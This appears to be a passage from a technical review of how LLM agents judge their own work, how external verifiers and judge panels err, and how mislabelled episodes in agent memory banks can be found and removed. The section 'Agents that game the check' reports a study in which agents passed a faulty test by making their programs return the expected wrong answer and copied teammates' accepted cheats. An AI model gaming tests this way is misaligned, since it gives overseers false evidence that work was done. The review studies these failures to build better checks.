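Checking answers against the true ones could only raise accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong rules out one option, so even a random second guess would help. Without this check, accuracy fell in every case. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

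Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per maths problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%, so the extra computation was more useful for fresh attempts than for criticism.

These models are long out of date, and later experiments have narrowed the conclusion. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when errors were inserted into models' reasoning, the models could recover before finishing their answers, even without special training in reasoning. However, an inserted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own misconception.

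Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had newer models revise their answers unaided and found that this works well when answers are easy to check. One task was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. They also used BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The table gives results per 100 questions.

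| Model and task | Correct at first | Correct after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

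On the exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled more than a quarter of its correct answers and fixed only slightly more wrong ones. It was evidently poor at identifying which answers to keep. Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the same computation for fresh attempts would have achieved more. On SAT, though, checking must have helped, since revision spoiled almost no correct answers.

Unaided self-judgment is therefore most reliable on tasks like SAT, for which a developer could easily write a program to check the answer.

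Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured judging separately from revising in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They used verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the success rate of the model that produced the answers. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 67% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 27 percentage points. Across 37 open models and nine benchmarks, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family.

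Models that solved problems better were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer reasoning models gained so little from self-judgment because they may already have corrected the errors they can recognise, so judging their answers afterwards catches few of the errors that remain. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

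### Learning with and without reliable feedback

An agent can also learn from feedback weaker than a success label. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an agent gains from also receiving the true answers. Their system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of short lessons. One model call attempts a task, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into small additions to the playbook. ACE never rewrites the whole playbook, because a model doing so can suddenly shorten it and lose most of its content.

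Zhang and colleagues built playbooks from practice tasks, with or without showing the true answers to the model that extracts the lessons. Besides AppWorld, they used two financial benchmarks. FiNER involves sorting items in financial reports into 139 categories, and Formula involves calculating financial quantities.

| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Playbook built with true answers | Playbook built without them |
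|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, FiNER | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Formula | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.1, AppWorld (standard tasks only) | 54.2% | 60.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.1, FiNER | 73.5% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.1, Formula | 73.0% | 84.5% | 76.5% |

On AppWorld, true answers made little difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback agents get from running code, since a failed command shows what to avoid next time. This feedback does not establish whether the agent completed the task, but it was enough to produce useful lessons. On FiNER, the model gets no signal when it chooses the wrong category, and DeepSeek V3.1 gained almost nothing without true answers. When it built its playbook during the test, its accuracy fell from 70.7% with no playbook to 67.3% without true answers, but rose to 76.7%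 with them.

The type of task does not explain everything. On Formula, true answers added 8 percentage points for GPT-5.1 but only 2.5 for DeepSeek V3.1.

Further tests on FiNER, in which the system apparently had the true answers, suggest that the quality of the feedback mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote the lessons. DeepSeek V3.1 reached 78.3% accuracy with its own lessons, 78.5% with lessons from GPT-5.1, and 76.6% with lessons from the weaker GPT-OSS-120B.

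Zhang and colleagues then told the model to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. With one harmful lesson in every five steps, accuracy was 76.1%, above the 71.1% of the playbook built without true answers. Accuracy fell below the starting level, to 66.7%, only when every step produced a harmful lesson. The system apparently tolerated many bad lessons as long as the others were based on correct feedback.

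### Why a stronger judge may not help

The simplest way to replace self-judgment is to have a stronger model grade the episodes. Asadolahi and colleagues tested this on a memory bank of factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. They compared the errors in the original grades with the errors of each new grader. If a memory has the self-grade r and the true value U, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error in its self-grade is

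b = r − U

If the new grader, or verifier, gives it a score V, the verifier's error is

ν = V − U

A good verifier gives scores that follow the truth, and its errors are unrelated to b.

| Verifier | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to be adversarial | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 |
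| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Best possible combination of the three | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Verifier that retrieves documents | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The larger GPT models' verdicts followed the truth more closely than the smallest model's, but their errors were more like Claude's. Combining the three models did not solve the problem, even when Asadolahi and colleagues used the true answers to find the best combination. When all three GPT models agreed on a verdict, it was right only 21% of the time.

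Asadolahi and colleagues then used each verifier to lower the scores of suspicious memories. The correlation between the stored scores and the truth started at 0.22. It rose to 0.32 with GPT-5.4 and 0.81 with the retrieval-based verifier, but fell to 0.06 with GPT-5.4-nano.

They also derived a formula for how much error a verifier can remove. Suppose the system moves each stored score Q a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's score:

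Q′ = Q − α(Q − V)

The verifier's error consists of a part that follows the self-grade's error and an unrelated part, η:

ν = βb + η

If β is 0, the verifier's errors are unrelated to the agent's. If β is 1, the verifier reproduces the agent's errors in full and adds its own. Since the stored score starts out as the self-grade, the error that remains after the correction is

(1 − α(1 − β)) · b + α · η

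With the best choice of α, the variance of the error falls by

(1 − β)² · Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² · Var(b) + Var(η))

Suppose Var(b) is 1 and Var(η) is 0.25. A verifier with β = 0 can remove 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance. With β = 0.8, it can remove only 0.04/0.29, or about 14%, even though its noise is the same. With β = 1, it can remove nothing, and any step towards its scores makes the bank worse.

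β is not the same as the correlations of about 0.3 in the table, because it also depends on how widely the two sets of errors vary. If they vary equally, a correlation of 0.3 gives β = 0.3 and Var(η) = 0.91, and the verifier could still remove 35% of the variance. Reaching that figure requires the best value of α, which a developer cannot calculate without some true answers. The formula also describes only how unevenly the scores are wrong and ignores any error that all of them share.

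Part of the correlation between the errors comes from their definition, because both subtract the same U. If half of the answers were correct and two graders judged them by independent coin tosses, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.5. This effect is smaller when few answers are correct, as seems to be the case here, but the correlation of 0.3 still overstates how far the models share blind spots.

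The test was small, with three banks of 100 memories each. Only 15 of the 144 memories that the agent had labelled as successes were correct. Factual questions also favour retrieval because a search can find the answer itself, whereas a search of public documents would not show where the shopper's order was going.

A larger experiment confirms that panels of models add less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

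9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

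A panel still has some value when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges in the main test averaged 67.5%, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average. Some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed.

Lu and colleagues found that models from other families make better judges. This does not contradict the results above, because a different model can help without being independent. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a judge can work through the problem instead of relying on remembered facts.

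### Checkers that reject good work

External verifiers also make errors, and rule-based checkers are often too strict. In one WebArena task, for example, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the checker accepted only the park's name. In Lù and colleagues' study, the official checkers recognised only 55.9% of real successes, with a precision of 83.8%. The table applies these rates, and those of the best GPT-4o judge, to a set of episodes that includes 100 real successes.

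| Source of labels | Real successes approved | Failures approved | Real successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official checkers | 56 | 11 | 44 |
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 36 | 17 |

The better choice depends on how the memory system uses the labels. The checkers would give Agent Workflow Memory fewer but cleaner examples. However, they would lead ReasoningBank to write warnings about 44 episodes in which the agent had done what the user wanted.

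Checkers are not always more precise than judges. On AssistantBench, a set of 33 tasks on live websites, the official checker's precision was 25.0%, compared with 77.8% for the GPT-4o judge. On WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, the checker's precision was 100%. Both figures are based on few episodes.

Strict rules can also change which agent appears better. On WebArena, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of its episodes and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. Under the official rules, the order reversed, with GPT-4o at 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL at 29.5%. A developer who chose between two memory systems by such scores could likewise pick the worse one.

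Many tasks have no checker, because someone has to write the rules for each task in advance. That is practical for a benchmark but rarely for requests that users make up as they go. If the shopper asks for a tactful reply to a complaint, a program can confirm that the reply contains the right order number, but not that it is tactful. A person can judge tact, but at a much higher cost. The experts behind AgentRewardBench knew the tasks and websites well, could open the websites when screenshots were not enough, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. Few developers could afford such a review for every episode of an agent in daily use.

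### Agents that game the check

An agent can also pass a check without doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

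In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. The record therefore resembled a memory bank labeled by an external verifier. Because of the faulty test, programs that cheated were wrongly labeled "accepted".

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When Vaid instead presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it.

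Models differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. These rates don't measure how often agents would game a sound test, because honest agents could not pass this one. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Correcting the label afterwards only partly reduced copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The cheats had passed the test, and they remained in the record as working examples of how to pass it. Vaid suggests accepting a program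 only after it has passed hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

The effect was weaker when agents passed on written notes instead of the full record. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

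## Finding and removing mislabelled episodes

When no external verifier can label every episode, a developer can still look for bad entries in the memory bank. They can check an entry before it is stored, while it is in storage, after the agent has used it for several tasks, or when the agent reads it. Later checks can use more evidence, but they leave a bad entry more time to mislead the agent.

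### Review before storage

Zhu and colleagues designed Execute-Distill-Verify to avoid the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent stores its own mistake as advice. The method uses three models for work that most agents give to one. Two models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model, which has not attempted the task, reads all four trajectories with the task's rules and the tools' replies. It picks the best attempt, putting compliance with the rules first, then accuracy, then efficiency. It then compares this attempt with the others to write one to three lessons.

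The two models that made the attempts then review each lesson separately, and it enters the bank only if both approve. They are instructed to reject a lesson by default and to approve it only if the trajectories support it, it describes a concrete situation, and it would change what an agent does. The models have no reference answers and do not rerun the task to test a lesson.

Zhu and colleagues built memory banks of lessons for tau2-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, then froze them and gave them to a single agent. The agent repeated the tasks the lessons came from in one experiment and attempted different tasks from the same domain in another. The table shows its average success rate.

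| Method of writing lessons | Same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| The agent reflects on its own single attempt | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt per task | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts per task | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 86.6% | 85.1% |

On new tasks, an agent's reflections on its own single attempts were worth almost nothing. Execute-Distill-Verify kept most of its advantage.

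Little of that advantage came from the review. The method solved 88.6% of repeated shop tasks with the review and 87.1% without it. Adding the same kind of review to ReasoningBank with four attempts raised its success rate only from 86.0% to 86.4%. Using one model for every role, in separate calls, gave success rates between 86.6% and 87.1%, depending on the model. The agent without memory solved 82.2% of these tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from the four attempts and the way the method turned them into lessons.

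The review did make the bank cleaner. People judged whether each proposed lesson was correct, and Zhu and colleagues compared different rules for accepting lessons from the same pool. Per 100 proposed lessons, the results were:

| Rule | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons kept | Share of kept lessons that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 72 | 8 | 90.0% |
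| Reviewer B approves | 70 | 6 | 91.7% |
| Both approve | 66 | 2 | 96.5% |

These figures also suggest that the reviewers' mistakes were largely unrelated. Reviewer A approved 40% of the wrong lessons and reviewer B approved 32%. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect 0.40 × 0.32, or about 13%, of the wrong lessons to be approved by both, and the actual share was 12%. Models that grade factual answers from memory have strongly correlated errors, but these reviewers could check the lessons against rules and tool replies, which may explain the difference. The estimate is rough because the published percentages would fit a pool of only 25 wrong lessons, three of which both reviewers approved.

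A cleaner bank may also let an agent use more lessons at once. With another model as the agent, ReasoningBank's success rate fell from 82.5% to 79.3% when the agent retrieved three lessons instead of one, while Execute-Distill-Verify's rose from 86.0% to 88.6%.

Building the bank used 1.85 times as many tokens as reflecting on single attempts, compared with 1.63 times for ReasoningBank with four attempts. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how four attempts per task can use less than twice as many tokens as one. Once the bank was built, the agent used 21% fewer tokens on shop tasks than without memory.

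The method depends on disagreement among the attempts or the reviewers. If all four attempts to redirect the shopper's order end in the address book, the third model has no better attempt for comparison, and the reviewers see four confirmations from the shop. Wrong lessons already in the bank can also influence the reviewers, who receive the task's rules and the retrieved lessons in the same block of text and may mistake an old lesson for a rule.

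### Testing a lesson on the decision behind it

A lesson can read well and still have no effect on the agent, or the opposite of the intended effect. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, test for this by going back to the decision that produced the lesson. In their method, Anchor, a model chooses up to five important steps from a finished episode, decides whether each action was good or bad, and writes a short hint about it. Anchor then restores the agent's input at that step and calculates the probability of each available action with and without the hint. It does not carry out any of the actions.

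Anchor uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the hint changes the probabilities. The divergence is 0 bits if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they have nothing in common. It must be at least 0.05 bits for a hint that supports a good action and 0.12 bits for one that warns against a bad action. If the agent has two available actions, a hint that raises the probability of the good one from 50% to 80% produces a change of 0.07 bits, which is enough. Raising it from 60% to 80% produces only 0.03 bits, so Anchor discards the hint.

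The change must also match the hint. A hint in favour of an action must raise the action's probability by at least 4 percentage points and make it the agent's most likely choice. A hint against an action must lower the action's probability by at least 10 percentage points or make a different action the most likely choice.

Yin and colleagues built banks from 200 ALFWorld tasks and tested them on 402 others, using the model Qwen3.5-27B.

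| Hints in the bank | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those that changed the probabilities enough | 74.9% |
| Those that also changed them in the right direction | 96.3% |

Most hints barely changed the probabilities of the agent's actions, but removing those hints improved the success rate by only 1.5 points. Filtering hints by the direction of the change added 21.4 points, so the main problem was hints that influenced the agent in the wrong way, including some that made the action they warned against more likely. The final bank held 41% fewer hints than the unfiltered one.

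The direction test checks whether a hint has the effect the model intended, not whether the model judged the action correctly. The model judges the action from the trajectory and the benchmark's feedback on the episode. If that feedback wrongly reported success, the model could decide that editing the address book was a good action, and a hint that persuaded the agent to do it again would pass the test. Yin and colleagues did not test Anchor with wrong feedback of this kind.

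The test can also miss important differences between actions. On ALFWorld, Anchor compares only the first token of each action, which is usually the verb, so it cannot distinguish taking a mug from taking a tomato. On WebShop, it compares up to five tokens. Anchor also requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not make available.

### Lowering the scores of suspect memories

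LUCID, the method proposed by Asadolahi and colleagues, corrects labels after episodes have entered the bank. On BIRD, it checks stored episodes for the three warning signs: failed or unstable queries, unexpected empty results and values absent from the question. If an episode labelled a success has any of these, LUCID relabels it a failure. The episode stays in the bank, and the agent can retrieve it as an example of a wrong answer.

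Some flagged episodes will be correct, so changing their labels does harm. Let ρ (rho) be the share of flagged episodes that really are wrong. Let g be the average gain from withdrawing the success label of a wrong episode, and h the average loss from withdrawing that of a correct one. The expected benefit per flagged episode is

ρg − (1 − ρ)h

This is positive when

ρ > h / (g + h)

If removing a bad memory helps as much as losing a good one hurts, removing the flagged episodes is worthwhile when more than 50% of them are wrong. If losing a good memory hurts three times as much as removing a bad one helps, the threshold is 75%. On BIRD, 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong, so removing them helps unless the loss from each good memory is at least nine times the gain from each bad one. This condition does not depend on how many of the wrong episodes LUCID finds. It missed most of them on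 BIRD, which limits the benefit but does no harm.

The 90% figure may overstate LUCID's precision on the labels it changes. LUCID can withdraw a success label only where the agent's own grader granted one, and the grader may already have rejected many of the flagged failures. Suppose the grader approved 90% of the correct queries among the flagged episodes, as it did overall. Of every 100 flagged episodes, 10 are correct, and 9 of those carry a success label. Precision among the changed labels would fall to 50% only if the grader had approved 9 of the 90 wrong ones. This seems unlikely, because it approved 76% of wrong answers overall.

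Asadolahi and colleagues ran the full set of 1,534 questions in two different random orders.

| Order of questions | No memory | Self-graded memory | Self-graded memory with LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.4% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Second | 52.4% | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| Average | 52.4% | 54.0% | 56.9% |

LUCID gained an average of 2.9 percentage points over self-graded memory, which gained 1.6 points over no memory. The 95% confidence intervals for LUCID's gain were 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second. Two orders are too few to show how much the gain usually varies from one order to another.

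A gain of this size fits the feedback model. About 34% of the memories the agent retrieved were wrong but labelled as successes. If LUCID removed the labels from a quarter of these, or 8.5% of retrieved memories, the model would predict an error rate about 3 percentage points lower (0.38 × 8.5).

High precision is not enough when few memories are correct. In the bank of factual answers, only 15 of the 144 memories labelled as successes were correct. When Asadolahi and colleagues withdrew 123 success labels at random, about 90% of those memories were wrong, as on BIRD, but they also lost the labels of about 13 of the 15 correct memories, and the correlation between scores and truth fell by 0.16. When they used a verifier that retrieved documents, they withdrew the same number of labels without losing any of the 15, and the correlation rose by 0.59. With so few correct memories, losing each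 one does a lot of harm, so h is large and the threshold is high.

Other tasks need their own warning signs. For the shopper's request, a developer could flag any episode where the agent was supposed to change an order but never submitted a change to the order itself. The developer wouldn't need the correct address to catch the address-book mistake this way, but would have to think of the rule first.

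### Judging a memory by later results

An agent's results on the tasks it attempts after retrieving an episode are further evidence of whether the episode is any good, and they require no extra tests. Xiong and colleagues use these results to decide which episodes to delete. Their rule removes an episode after at least five retrievals if the agent did badly on the later tasks on average. For example, the agent that identifies network attacks loses an episode if it gets fewer than half of those tasks right.

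The rule needs no separate trial runs, but the later tasks need success labels too, and the result depends heavily on where those labels come from. The table shows each agent's success rate without and with deletion. In each column, the labels used for deleting episodes and for admitting them to the bank came from the same source.

| Agent | Labels from ground truth | Labels from a model |
|---|---|---|
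| Health records | 38.9% → 42.7% | 31.4% → 32.0% |
| Driving | 50.9% → 51.8% | 37.0% → 34.0% |
| Network attacks | 63.3% → 67.7% | 60.7% → 53.1% |

Deleting episodes helped all three agents when the labels came from ground truth, but made two of them worse when the labels came from a model. The network agent lost more than 7 points. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the tasks, which led it to misjudge results and remove useful episodes.

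The judge's error rates show how the rule can fail. Suppose the agent really succeeds on a share a of the tasks for which it retrieves a particular memory. If the judge has sensitivity s and leniency l, the average verdict on those tasks will be about

l + (s − l) · a

The average therefore lies between l and s, however good or bad the memory is. The self-grader on BIRD had a leniency of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.90. Even a memory that always led to failure would average about 0.76, so a deletion threshold of 0.5 would hardly ever remove it. A very strict judge would make the system delete good memories. If it recognised only 45% of successes, a memory that always led to success would average at most about 0.45, which is below the threshold.

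Chance also matters when the system decides after only five tasks. If an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, about the rate of the network agent, a memory that has no effect on its results still has about a 32% chance of failing the first check because the agent succeeds on two or fewer of the five tasks. This would happen even with perfect labels. Requiring more retrievals would reduce the number of harmless memories that fail, but bad memories would stay in use longer.

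Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting episodes that the agent had not retrieved recently. When they used ground-truth labels and deleted unhelpful episodes as well, the health-records agent kept 248 episodes instead of 1,012 and its accuracy was 42.9%, so most of the episodes it had stored were evidently unnecessary.

Later evidence can also improve the judge. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a critic, a model that estimates, before the agent acts, how likely the action is to advance the task. When the episode ends, several further model calls each read the whole trajectory and label every action as productive or unproductive, and the majority label is used. The bank stores this label with the situation, the action, what happened next and the critic's original estimate.

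Before judging a new action, the critic receives similar past actions, half productive and half unproductive. These examples can show where its earlier judgments were too confident, such as when it approved a sensible-looking shell command that failed because a file was missing.

Zeng and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with labels from fixed rules, which the critic never saw. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the critic's confidence and the share of actions that were productive, and AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table compares GPT-5.4 using the experience bank with the same model stating its confidence without it.

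| Benchmark | Calibration error, without bank | Calibration error, with bank | AUROC, without bank | AUROC, with bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| InterCode-Bash (shell commands) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

A critic could achieve a low calibration error by predicting the average success rate for every action, without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The higher AUROC rules out that explanation for the improvement. Hindsight labels can therefore be useful even when a model assigns them without ground truth.

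However, the labels are still a model's judgments, so they share the weakness of self-judged results in Xiong and colleagues' deletion rule. Hindsight helps when the consequences of an action appear before the episode ends, as with the missing file. The shopper's agent receives only a saved address and a confirmation, so a model reading the whole trajectory could label the edit as productive in every vote. The critic would then retrieve the edit as a productive example and could approve the next one more confidently. Retrieving unproductive examples as well offers some protection, but only if the bank contains a relevant one.

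### Checking the source when reading a lesson

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent check a lesson when using it, whereas the methods so far decide what the bank should contain or how its contents should be labelled. The paper's system, WikiTrace, stores each episode in three linked layers: up to three short lessons, a summary of why the episode succeeded or failed, and the complete trajectory. The agent starts each new task with all the lessons in its input, along with pointers to the three past episodes with the most similar tasks.

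The agent is instructed to open the source of a lesson whenever an action fails, or when the lesson lacks necessary detail, comes from a failed episode or contradicts another lesson. In one case, a lesson from a failed attempt at a Minecraft crafting task ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful episode, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with only the lessons followed the wrong one and failed.

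Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight task sets from five benchmarks, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone.

They also measured how often memory makes the agent fail tasks it could already solve. Of the tasks it had solved in at least two of three runs without memory, the agent failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. It failed 9.7% when it repeated the tasks without memory, so the failures with memory are partly due to chance.

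To find out how many failures memory had caused, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol examine 355 cases, from several memory systems, in which an agent failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model attributed 52% of these failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 20% the memory was wrong, in 12% the agent applied a valid memory to an unsuitable task, and in the rest it misused a valid memory or overlooked a better one. Wrong or unsuitable memories caused 26 failures with the lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

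Access to the sources may not explain the whole improvement. The agent opened a source in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, and it did better than the agent with only the lessons even in runs where it opened none. In those runs, it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The agent with only the lessons was not told to check them, so that instruction may have made WikiTrace's agent more selective. Testing an agent with the instruction but no sources would show how much of the gain came from caution.

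When the agent opened a source, the evidence changed its plan in 43% of runs. Those runs scored 8.3 points higher than runs of the same tasks with the lessons alone. The gain was 4.4 points when the source confirmed the plan or the agent didn't use it. The agent chose when to look, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

WikiTrace addresses wrong lessons more directly than wrong labels. In these experiments, the benchmarks supplied a success or failure label for every source episode. If a success label was false, the agent could discover this only from evidence in the trajectory. For example, it could catch the mistake if it opened the trajectory and noticed a note on the address page that changes apply to future orders. Without such a note, the trajectory would appear to confirm the lesson. Lee and colleagues also point out that putting every lesson in the agent's input will become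 impractical as the bank grows.

### What each repair can miss

The experiments above used different models, tasks and information about past outcomes, so their gains do not show which repair works best. Execute-Distill-Verify, LUCID and the Critic Experience Bank worked without true success labels, while Anchor and WikiTrace used feedback from the benchmarks.

| Repair | What it assumes | Errors it cannot catch |
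|---|---|---|
| Execute-Distill-Verify | At least one attempt or reviewer will expose the mistake | Misconceptions shared by both reviewers |
| Anchor | The model correctly judged the original action | Persuasive hints based on a wrong judgment |
| LUCID | Warning signs are rare in correct episodes | Wrong results that look normal |
| Deletion after poor results | Later success labels are accurate and numerous enough | Bad memories that the agent rarely retrieves, or that a lenient judge keeps approving |
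| Critic Experience Bank | An action's effects become visible before the episode ends | Harm that appears only afterwards |
| WikiTrace | The trajectory contains the missing evidence, and the agent looks for it | Mistakes that left no trace in the trajectory |

Some of these methods could catch errors that others miss. For example, LUCID's warning signs could justify withdrawing a label that both reviewers in Execute-Distill-Verify had accepted. A delayed outcome, such as a complaint about a parcel delivered to the wrong address, could reveal a mistake that left no sign in the trajectory.

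Each lesson needs a link to its episode, as in WikiTrace, so that a developer who finds a mislabelled episode can correct the label and remove the advice drawn from it together.
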